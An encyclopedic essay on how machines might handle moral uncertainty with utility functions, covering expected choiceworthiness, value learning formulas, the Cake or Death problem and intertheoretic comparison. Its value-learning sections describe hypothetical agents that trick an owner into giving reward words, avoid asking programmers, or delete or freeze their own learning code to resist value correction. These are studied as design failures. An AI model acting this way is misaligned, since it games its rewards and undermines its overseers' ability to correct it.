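# Modelling moral uncertainty in machine decisions with utility functions

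## Moral uncertainty, utility functions and why the two were joined

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right. A person or a machine can know all the facts of a situation and still be morally uncertain, because the facts do not determine how much a stranger's interests count or whether killing is ever acceptable. Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed that machines handle this uncertainty with the mathematics economists use to analyze gambles. The designer gives each moral view a probability and scores each available action under each view, and the machine chooses the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. The proposal relies on utility functions, which give each outcome a number so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected number.

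### Knowing the facts without knowing what is right

Suppose a rescue robot is in a flooding mine. Five miners are stuck in a lower gallery that will fill with water within minutes. The robot can stop the water by bringing down the roof of an upper tunnel, but a sixth miner lies injured there, can't be moved in time, and would die in the collapse.

The robot may not know whether the fallen rock would hold the water back or whether the sixth miner is still alive. This is factual uncertainty, and better sensors would reduce it. With perfect sensors, the robot would know that the collapse would kill one person and save five, and that if it did nothing, the one would live and the five would drown. It would still not know whether causing one death to prevent five is permissible, and further measurements would not help answer that question.

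Less dramatic cases have the same structure. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether eating out is morally permissible.

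MacAskill and colleagues argue that hardly anyone is entitled to be certain about contested moral questions. Intelligent, well-read people disagree about them after long reflection, and each may have arguments or experiences that the others lack. People also tend to be overconfident. In psychological research they cite, subjects who called themselves 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can run that test on fundamental moral claims, because there are no verified answers to check them against, so applying the finding to ethics is an extrapolation. It seems a fair one, since it would be odd if people were well calibrated only where they are never corrected.

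Some philosophers hold that moral uncertainty should not affect what anyone does, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls externalism. For externalists, what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on the agent's beliefs about the facts, but not on the agent's beliefs about morality. Weatherson, an externalist, objects that a person who acts on her moral uncertainty cares about rightness as such, when she should care about the people affected. Harman, another externalist, argues that if moral beliefs helped determine what one ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, which she denies.

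MacAskill and colleagues respond to this with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but finds the opposite view plausible too. The risotto is better on one of her views and worse on neither, so choosing the foie gras seems a mistake of some kind, even if animals turn out not to matter. The externalist objections are also much weaker when applied to a machine. The designer of the mine robot has to write a decision rule before the flood, and cannot use "act on the true moral theory" without knowing which theory is true.

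### Two rival theories, credence and choiceworthiness

A moral theory here is a view that ranks or scores the available actions as morally better or worse. Most worked examples contrast utilitarianism with deontology.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that an act is right if and only if the total good it produces for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than for any alternative. They took pleasure to be the only basic good and pain the only basic evil. Each person's good counts equally, and it makes no basic difference whether an agent caused a death or failed to prevent it. On this view, if the six miners are alike in other respects, the robot must bring down the roof.

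Deontologists judge acts by whether they conform to moral norms. In the most familiar versions of deontology, some acts are wrong however good their results, even when one such act would prevent several others of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates this with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. A utilitarian must approve of the killing if it has no other relevant effects, whereas a deontologist forbids it.

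Deontologists disagree about whether such a prohibition applies in the mine case. Those who focus on intention may be able to allow the collapse, because the robot foresees the miner's death without aiming at it or using it as a means. Those who focus on causing death will count the collapse as a killing and rule it out. Yet many of them permit an agent to redirect an existing threat, as when someone turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a track where it will hit one. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 63% of the 1,736 respondents favoured turning the trolley and 13% opposed it, according to PhilPeople's *Trolley problem*. Most of the others were undecided, found the question unclear or thought it had no true answer. The strict view, under which the robot must leave the roof alone, conflicts most plainly with utilitarianism.

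A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a moral theory being correct. Credences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the theories under consideration, so a robot might have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in strict deontology. Choiceworthiness is the score a theory gives an action, representing the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Some theories specify how much better one action is than another, while others only rank them.

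With these two inputs, an agent can maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC): it multiplies each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest sum. In the mine case, the answer depends on how bad one killing is under deontology compared with four extra deaths under utilitarianism, and neither theory provides a way to make that comparison.

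### Expected utility and the source of its numbers

MEC borrows its form from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty. An option's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the formula to a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. With utilities of 100 for a cure, 90 for relief and −100 for death, the calculation takes two lines:

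EU(A) = 1 × 90 = 90

EU(B) = EU(C) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

Jill should prescribe A, although she is certain one of the other drugs would do better. A rule that picks the option most likely to be best would never select A. The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability, and defenders of MEC apply the same reasoning to moral theories.

The utilities in this example are stipulated, but in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains their method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam's utility is set at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. The traveller then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds change until she is indifferent between the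 two options. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

The method presupposes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
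- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, for the agent, as B.
- *Independence.* If the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does so when both become part of a larger gamble: a given chance of B, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of A, and otherwise C.

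The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent whose preferences violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose it holds A, will swap A for B and B for C, and then will pay a small sum to swap C for A. It ends up with A again, minus the payment, and the cycle can repeat. Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Many people deny that they would accept any risk of death for ten dollars, but they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

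The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The proof builds the function much as the traveller example does. Completeness and transitivity order the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity guarantees that each outcome in between has a matching lottery over the worst and the best, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the utility. Independence lets the agent replace an outcome with its matching lottery inside any larger gamble, so every gamble reduces to some chance of the best outcome, and a higher chance is better. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) writes out the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

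Preferences determine this utility function except for its scale and zero point. Someone could instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the traveller's choices stay the same. The ratios between gaps also stay the same, so the gap from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the gap from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale. But calling one outcome twice as good as another is meaningless, and the theorem does not relate one agent's units to another's.

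The theorem also does not restrict what the outcomes are or why the agent prefers some of them, so it can be applied to moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the description of an outcome can include the act itself and the identity and motives of the person who acted, and that its utility can stand for choiceworthiness in general. A deontologist can therefore assign a very low utility to "five miners live and the robot has killed one" without making any claim about total happiness. If a moral theory's ranking of risky options satisfies the axioms, the theory has a utility function, and an agent can begin to weigh that theory against others.

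In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) raised an early doubt that one could simply feed moral uncertainty into expected utility theory and "crank the wheel", because many moral theories hold that one should not always maximise expected utility. An absolute ban on killing, for example, is hard to reconcile with the theory's continuity axiom.

### Decision processes and reward functions

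In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, programmers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each move. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A discount factor between 0 and 1 often shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

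For the mine robot, a state might record the water level and the position of each miner, and the actions would include driving, digging and bringing down the roof. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, connected this framework to moral theories by replacing reward with choiceworthiness. Each theory has its own function, which scores every move from one state to the next. A utilitarian function could subtract one point for each death, whatever the cause, so that the collapse scores −1 and inaction −5. A strict deontological function could subtract one point for each killing by the robot, which gives −1 for the collapse and 0 for inaction. An agent faces an ordinary learning problem if it has only one of these functions, but has to find a compromise if it has credence in both theories.

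AI researchers also use the term moral uncertainty without any named moral theory in mind. Yudkowsky uses it in *Moral uncertainty* to describe an agent with an "uncertain utility function", one whose values differ between possible worlds. His example is an agent that values cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he did not. Such an agent has a reason to study political history, because who shot Kennedy affects how much it should value cake. The mathematics is the same whether the probabilities attach to theories that philosophers have worked out or to any utility function that might be the correct one.

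### Why machine builders took the idea up

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral judgement into machines. In a 2017 paper, Bogosian argued that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality rather than program them with a single moral theory. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) reports two reasons he gave. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and their discussions can turn into ideological conflict. The second is that when opinion is widely divided among theories, a machine that follows only one of them is statistically unlikely to judge correctly.

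The first reason is practical. A utilitarian and a deontologist who could never agree on a single theory for the mine robot might still agree on a credence in each, since people can bargain over numbers in a way they seldom can over principles. But some of their original disagreement would return when they had to choose the numbers.

Survey figures illustrate the second reason. Takeshita and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of philosophers supported consequentialism (the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs), 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, which starts from good character. If those shares were the right credences, a machine built on the most popular theory would have a 63% chance of following a false one. Its chance of reaching a wrong verdict would be lower, because a false theory often gives the right verdict. Support for turning the trolley was about twice as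 high as support for consequentialism, so many philosophers who favour other theories must have reached the consequentialist answer for different reasons. Bogosian's statistical argument is strongest in cases like the flooded mine, where the theories give different verdicts.

Designers could also train a machine on ordinary people's moral judgements instead of moral theories. Takeshita and colleagues object that such a machine would inherit any errors in present common sense and have no way to correct them. By their account, Bogosian holds that this approach is also unlikely to resolve moral dilemmas or politically divisive issues, because people's judgements conflict on these too. The AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* adds that representing moral uncertainty makes a system safer, because the system is less likely to act on overconfidence and do something people would find morally reprehensible.

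As Takeshita and colleagues describe it, Bogosian's framework defines a decision by five elements: the decision-maker, the time, the set of possible actions, the set of moral theories being considered, and a function that assigns each theory a credence. A further rule uses these to rank the actions from more to less appropriate. Bogosian adopted a version of MEC for this rule, with added steps for theories that only rank actions and for theories whose scores share no common unit.

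The paper described this framework but ran no experiments, so it gave no evidence of how such a machine would behave. Takeshita and colleagues, who applied the method to language models, wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet implemented and tested the idea. That may have been true of language models, but Ecoffet and Lehman had already trained reinforcement learning agents to act under moral uncertainty in small grid worlds modelled on trolley problems.

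## Turning a probability distribution over values into one utility function

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness takes its credences as given. A machine meant to learn what matters must update its credences as it observes more, and its decision rule must account for those future updates. Dewey, Bostrom and Armstrong developed closely related versions of such a rule between 2011 and 2015.

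### Dewey's value learner

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that a very capable reinforcement learning agent would often work against people's goals, because those goals differ from maximising expected reward. It proposes building value learners instead, which start out not knowing their utility function and update their beliefs about it from evidence.

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates the difference between a reinforcement learner and a value learner with an AI whose owner keeps remarking that some of its actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to aim at hearing the word as often as possible, and would trick the owner into saying it. A value learner would gain nothing from such a trick, because it treats the word as evidence about something else it values, and the trick would make that evidence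 less reliable.

Dewey gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability given an interaction history, which is the record of everything the agent has done and observed. To evaluate an action, the agent goes through every complete history that could follow it, up to some final time, and works out how probable each one is. For each history it also works out how probable each utility function would be in the light of that history, and averages the functions' scores accordingly. With h for a complete history, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

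Σ_h P(h | past, a) × [ Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h) ]

Two probabilities therefore weight every score. P(h | past, a) expresses uncertainty about what will happen, and P(U | h) expresses uncertainty about what is valuable. P(U | h) depends on the whole history, including the part that hasn't happened yet, so the agent judges a possible future by what it would have learned about value by the end of it.

The design resembles AIXI, as joaolkf and RogerDearnaley note in *Value Learning*. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, which considers every computable environment consistent with its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which score whole histories. However, some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. Researchers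 sometimes interpret the probability missing from these predictions as the chance that the agent dies, in which case the utility function also needs a value for histories that break off.

### Armstrong's formula

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses possible worlds where Dewey uses histories. The agent chooses

argmax_a Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

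The symbols have the following meanings:

- *a* is one of the available actions, and "argmax" picks the action for which the rest of the expression is largest.
- *w* is a possible world, a complete course of events that includes what the agent does later and what anyone tells it.
- *e* is the evidence so far, and P(w | e, a) is the probability that w is the actual world, given that evidence and supposing that the agent chooses a.
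- *u* is one of the candidate utility functions, and u(w) is the score it gives to world w.
- *C(u)* is the "fact" that u is the correct utility function, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability of that fact in world w. In every world, these probabilities add up to 1 across the candidates.

By a "moral fact", Armstrong means any fact that programmers have designed the agent to treat as relevant to its morality. He takes no position on whether there are objective moral truths. If the programmers make C(u) depend on what a certain official says, the official's words determine which utility function is correct for the agent. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral truths, might want to drop the C and write P(u | w). Armstrong keeps it because an agent could have any motivations, and might ignore the true morality even if one existed. P(C(u) | w) describes how the agent works, and whether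 it also matches what is right depends on the designer.

Armstrong also criticises Dewey for failing to separate worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose a machine can send medicine to a remote outpost from which it will never hear again, and there is a 0.5 chance that anyone there is alive. One utility function counts lives saved and is correct if there are survivors. The other counts medicine conserved and is correct if there are none. Sending the medicine scores 10 on the first function if there are survivors, and 0 in every other case. Armstrong's formula gives 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5, because the first function is certainly correct in the worlds where it scores 10. An agent that relies only on its history has a credence of 0.5 in that function and expects it to score 5, so it calculates 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The two methods differ only when the facts that determine which function is correct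 also affect the scores, but moral evidence and ordinary facts are often connected in this way.

### The mixture utility

The inner sum in Armstrong's formula does not mention the agent's actions or its present evidence. For any world w, it takes the scores that the candidate functions give to w, weights them by their credences in w, and yields a single number. Anything that yields one number for each world is a utility function. It can have its own symbol:

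U*(w) = Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w)

With this mixture utility, U*, the agent chooses argmax_a Σ_w P(w | e, a) × U*(w), the same expected utility calculation that Jill used to choose a drug. An agent uncertain about values is therefore an ordinary maximiser with a more complicated utility function. It satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a programmer can build it without a new theory of choice.

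For example, suppose the mine robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which subtracts one point for each death, and 0.4 in strict deontology. We assume for now that the two theories share a scale, on which deontology subtracts five points when the robot kills someone. The robot's designer has also decided that if the operators instruct it never to kill, its credence in utilitarianism should fall to 0.1.

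| World | Credence in utilitarianism | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Mixture utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, robot brings down the roof | 0.6 | −1 | −5 | −2.6 |
| No instruction, robot does nothing | 0.6 | −5 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Instruction never to kill, robot brings down the roof | 0.1 | −1 | −5 | −4.6 |
| Instruction never to kill, robot does nothing | 0.1 | −5 | 0 | −0.5 |

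Without the instruction, the robot brings down the roof, because −2.6 is better than −3.0. After the instruction, it leaves the roof alone. Someone who saw only the last column could mistake it for the utility function of a machine that has no moral doubts and gives great weight to what its operators say.

MEC is the special case of Armstrong's formula in which each theory has the same credence in every world. The credences can then move outside the sum over worlds, leaving each theory's expected score multiplied by the credence in that theory. Armstrong's formula also allows credences to differ from world to world, which lets the agent learn. Armstrong notes that the agent does not have to store a list of worlds or candidate functions, as long as it can calculate or estimate the weighted sum.

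### Describing the right function without writing it down

Bostrom considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must find a utility function that captures it. Philosophers do not even agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract terms, let alone in terms that a computer could use. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains Bostrom's way round the difficulty, which adapts Dewey's proposal. The programmer gives the AI a description that the right function must fit, called a value criterion, and leaves the AI to work out which function fits it. Petersen writes the result as

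Û(w) = Σ_i U_i(w) × P(ν(U_i) | w)

where ν(U_i) means that the function U_i meets the criterion. This is Armstrong's inner sum with ν in place of C. An agent that is 3% confident in U₁ and 17% confident in U₂ acts for the time being on 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ and so on through the rest of the pool.

In Bostrom's example of a criterion, the AI's goal is to realise the values described on a piece of paper in a sealed envelope, which it hasn't read. Possible worlds differ in what is written on the paper, and in a world where the text is clear, one utility function has probability 1 and the others 0. The AI's moral uncertainty therefore becomes factual uncertainty about the text, which it can reduce by studying the person who wrote it.

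Petersen adds that such an AI would have little incentive to harm people in the meantime, because it would think it fairly probable that the paper forbids this. Suppose a plan that injures people would gain 10 points if the paper does not mention injury and lose 100 if it does. Even if the AI is 90% sure the paper does not mention injury, the plan's score under the mixture is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the AI rejects it. The AI is cautious because the possible loss is so large, and it would lose this caution if no function in the pool penalized injuries.

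*Superintelligence 21* summarises more ambitious criteria from Bostrom's book. In Paul Christiano's proposal, the right values are those a specific simulated person would report after a large amount of computation, with the ability to make virtual copies of himself. The programmers would define that person mathematically, as the simplest system that matches detailed data about a real human. If humans find no better way to specify their values, Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" proposal would have the AI adopt whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values.

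Petersen objects on philosophical grounds to calling any of this value learning. Learning means correcting oneself against a standard, Petersen argues, so an agent that corrects a supposedly final goal must be using some further standard, and that standard is its real final goal. Bostrom accepts this. "Learning does not change the goal", he writes, and adds that only the AI's beliefs about the goal change. The mixture utility fits this description, since U* is the same function before and after the operators speak to the mine robot. What the fixed standard is matters more than whether the process counts as learning. Petersen's more practical complaint is that the criterion leaves much of the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to write a description that stays largely under human control and from which a machine can infer values.

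### Cake or Death

The formula is easy to get slightly wrong, and a small error can reverse the agent's attitude to learning. Armstrong shows this with an example named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. It has a credence of 0.5 in a utility function that counts cakes as good and 0.5 in one that counts deaths as good. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which function is correct, and their answer will remove all its uncertainty.

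There are three possible worlds. In the first, the agent asks, hears that cake is moral and bakes one cake. In the second, it asks, hears that death is moral and causes three deaths. In the third, it does not ask. It compares half a point for one cake with one and a half points for three deaths, and chooses the deaths.

The mistake is to replace P(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct in a given world, with P(C(u) | e, a), its probability given the agent's present evidence and proposed action. Armstrong describes this as a common way to write the formula. The agent doesn't know what answer it will get, so on present evidence each function has a probability of 0.5 whether it asks or not. It uses those figures in every world, so it always values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5:

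Asking: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

Not asking: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent decides not to ask, and kills three people. It mistakenly uses its present values to judge what it would do after receiving an answer. In the first world, its later self will be sure that cake is correct and will bake one, which is then worth a full point. The agent gives this cake only half a point because it still has a credence of 0.5 in death.

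With the correct probabilities, cake has a credence of 1 in the first world and death has a credence of 1 in the second. In the third world, nothing changes:

Asking: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Not asking: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent now asks. The half-point difference is the value of the answer, which lets the agent bake a cake in the one case where a cake is right. Armstrong calls the original mistake the naive Cake or Death problem. The corrected formula does not prevent the "sophisticated" version, in which the agent can predict or influence the answer.

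*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a more realistic machine with the same fault. The machine learns to rate outcomes from labelled examples, and so far it gives high ratings to outcomes full of animatronic figures that mimic happy people. It predicts that more examples would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. If it can modify itself and always takes the action with the highest current rating, it may therefore delete the part of itself that learns from examples. Programmers could try to protect that code, but Soares doubts that anyone could trust the protection once the system was powerful enough to model and modify itself.

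### Too large to compute, and unstable when shortened

Petersen reports that Bostrom calls his own version "wildly computationally intractable". If an agent has ten possible actions at each step and ten possible observations after each action, each step can go 100 ways, which gives 10⁴⁰ histories over twenty steps. The agent would have to score each history under every function in the pool. AIXI, the model behind Dewey's proposal, is uncomputable, meaning that no program could carry out its calculation exactly, however long it ran.

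One defence is that the formula was meant as a definition, not a program. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) separates defining the behaviour we want from an AI system from computing it, and allows hopelessly impractical schemes as answers to the first problem. Shah assumes so much computing power and data that a researcher could place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with false memories, and watch what the person does. Shah also lists difficulties that this assumption hides: a real system might act on its utility function before its estimate of the function had converged, meet situations unlike those it learned from, or get stuck on a poor solution during its search.

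The first of these is odd, because a mixture utility is meant to let a machine act well before it has finished learning. The exact formula accounts for all the remaining uncertainty. A machine that can only approximate the formula has to leave something out, and the obvious simplifications lead to worse decisions.

The way to save the most computation is to act on the single most probable utility function. One participant in the *Superintelligence 21* discussion thought this was better than averaging and closer to how children infer other people's goals. He argued that an agent that averages may do a little for each of several goals without committing to any. That can happen, but acting on the most probable function is worse when the stakes are unequal. An AI that was 90% sure the sealed paper did not mention injury would ignore the 10% chance that it did and carry out the harmful plan.

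An agent can also reduce computation by looking only a few steps ahead. Suppose it considers just the next three steps, and this window moves forward with time. At step 2 it will be able to take 1 point at step 3 or give that up for 5 points at step 5. At step 0 the agent can see only as far as step 3, so it wants the 1 point. It also foresees that at step 2, when its window reaches step 5, it will give the point up. If it can rewrite its own code, it has a reason to stop the window from moving.

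For a value learner, the moving window also affects the credences. At step 0 the agent judges everything by the credences it expects to have at step 3, while its later self will act on the credences it expects to have at step 5. Anything it learns about value in between will look like a change for the worse, so it has a motive to prevent that learning. The approximation brings back the naive Cake or Death problem, which the original formula avoided. This is a serious weakness because the proposal's main attraction is that the agent is willing to learn, and any machine that people could build would have to approximate.

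### Uncertainty that no observation could resolve

Even the exact formula treats some moral uncertainty as certainty. Yudkowsky imagines a fair quantum coin that someone flips inside a sealed box and then destroys with explosives. One utility function is correct if the coin landed heads, and another if it landed tails. An agent that believes it can never learn the result will behave from then on as if it were certain of a single utility function, the equally weighted average of the two.

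This follows from the formula, because every world in which the coin landed heads has a matching world that differs only in that the coin landed tails. The two are equally probable whatever the agent does, so the agent can replace each pair with one world worth 0.5u₁(w) + 0.5u₂(w). These weights never change, and the agent has no reason to seek information about them, because none is available. In the Cake or Death case, an agent whose programmers could never answer would kill three people every time, just like an agent that was certain that a cake and a death were each worth half a point.

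Yudkowsky concludes that moral uncertainty must be resolvable by some conceivable observation to function as uncertainty. This condition is hard to meet for the theories that philosophers argue about. Armstrong allows P(C(u) | w) to stay strictly between 0 and 1 even in a world where the agent has gathered all the morally relevant information, and a dispute between utilitarians and deontologists may well be such a case. If nothing the mine robot could observe bears on its credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it has a fixed moral code that blends the two theories in those proportions. It can learn only if its designer links the credences to something it can observe, such as the operators' instruction in the table above.

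### What the designer must still supply

The conversion assumes a pool of utility functions, a prior (the credences the agent starts with) and a rule for what counts as moral evidence. Dewey states explicitly that a value learner can learn any utility function, but only if its designers first tell it what counts as evidence.

If the pool leaves out the right function, that function has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. A participant in the *Superintelligence 21* discussion asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool that contains an adequate function. Even a large pool may not be enough, because the functions must also keep their meaning as the machine's model of the world changes. Soares gives the example of a system trained to produce diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then develops a better theory of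 physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may no longer find any carbon atoms in its model, in which case it would rate nearly all outcomes as equally good. Its choices would then depend on the tiny remaining probability that the world contains fundamental carbon atoms.

The prior matters most when the evidence cannot distinguish between two utility functions. Soares imagines training examples that label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. A function that values happy people and one that values anything that looks like a happy person both fit these examples. By Bayes's rule, the ratio of their probabilities remains the same as in the prior, however many such examples the machine sees.

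A utility function with a small prior can still determine what the machine does. Suppose the same resources could support one happy person or 1,000 animatronic figures, and the machine has a credence of 0.99 in the first function and 0.01 in the second. The person scores 1 on both functions, so the mixture gives 1. The figures score 0 on the first function and 1,000 on the second, so the mixture gives 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The machine builds the figures, although it is 99% sure that they are worthless. Averaging protected people in the envelope case, but it works against them here because the large value comes from the function that wrongly values the figures.

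As a remedy, Soares considers having the machine identify where its examples provide little information and ask its operators. He doubts this would be easy. A machine might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers had lost interest.

The evidence rule in the formula is P(C(u) | w), which has to specify how strongly each possible course of events supports each function. The *Superintelligence 21* discussion shows how much depends on the details. One participant objected that an owner's shout of "friendly" creates the training example, so a clever machine could conclude that it should force the owner to keep shouting. Others replied that this depends on how the machine models the word. If it treats the word as a result of the action being good, making the owner say it more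 often does not make any action better. The designer has to build in that model and decide whose words count and how much. For the mine robot, that includes deciding how much weight to give an operator who has not heard about the injured miner in the upper tunnel, and how much to give the shouts of the five miners below.

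## Putting rival moral theories on a common scale

The mixture utility adds up scores from different utility functions, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same in each. In the mine case, the designer assumed this. Neither utilitarianism nor deontology implies that a killing should subtract five points rather than two or fifty. An intertheoretic comparison is a statement of how much one theory's unit of value is worth in another's units. Philosophers disagree about how to make such comparisons, and some doubt that any could be true.

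### Why the formula needs an exchange rate

MEC tells the agent to choose the action a with the highest value of

EC(a) = Σ_i p_i × CW_i(a)

where p_i is the credence in theory i and CW_i(a) is the choiceworthiness of a on that theory. Suppose an agent has three options and credence in two theories:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | 0 | 80 | 100 |

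Taking the numbers at face value gives

EC(A) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

EC(B) = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 80 = 36.8

EC(C) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40

The agent picks C, the worst option according to the more likely theory, because Theory 2's numbers are ten times as large. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the size of the unit. Dividing all of Theory 2's scores by 100 would not change how it ranks any option or gamble. The totals would then be 6, 5.12 and 0.4, and the agent would pick A.

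Let w be the number of Theory 1 points that one Theory 2 point is worth. The totals are 6 for A, 4.8 + 32w for B and 40w for C. A wins if w is below 0.0375, C wins if w is above 0.6, and B wins in between. MEC cannot pick an option without a value for w. Each theory's zero point doesn't affect the ranking, since adding a constant to one theory's scores changes every option's total by the same amount.

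In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) use two theories about population to show how much can depend on the choice of common scale. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. A policy that halves average wellbeing but quadruples the population doubles the total, so it is an improvement according to total utilitarianism but not according to average utilitarianism.

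One could match the two scales in worlds with one person, where total and average wellbeing are equal. In a world of eight billion people, one more unit of wellbeing for everyone would then count for eight billion on the total view and one on the average view. Even an agent with far more credence in the average view would follow the total view in nearly every decision about population size. If one instead matched the scales in worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the agent would follow the average view in nearly all of these decisions.

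### Rules that do without a common unit

An agent can avoid the problem by never comparing scores across theories. Under My Favourite Theory, the simplest rule of this kind, the agent follows only the theory in which it has the highest credence. In the example that is Theory 1, so the agent picks A whatever the value of w.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) grant that this rule is easy to apply, but object that its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 0.1 in ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. Each version of utilitarianism has a credence of 0.09, so egoism is the favourite. The rule can then require an act that this person is 90% sure is wrong.

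Gustafsson and Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two views as one theory only if they could never disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, by this standard, a person may have credence in a vast number of theories, with less than 1% of their credence in the favourite. Gustafsson has since given up the rule. It can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than another available series, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence.

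My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem by choosing the action most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord compare the two rules using Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has a credence of 0.4 in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in a view that forbids eating pork. Her favourite theory, the first, permits only the pie. The linguine has a 0.5 probability of being permissible, the highest of the three dishes, so My Favourite Option selects it.

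Neither rule takes account of the stakes. On the human-centred view, Kira stands to lose a slightly nicer dinner. On the other views, the wrong choice means slaughtering creatures that matter or breaking an absolute prohibition. MacAskill and Ord, in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that an agent should weigh these stakes as well as the probabilities. Newberry and Ord think it plausible that maximizing expected choice-worthiness (MEC) would lead Kira to choose the curry.

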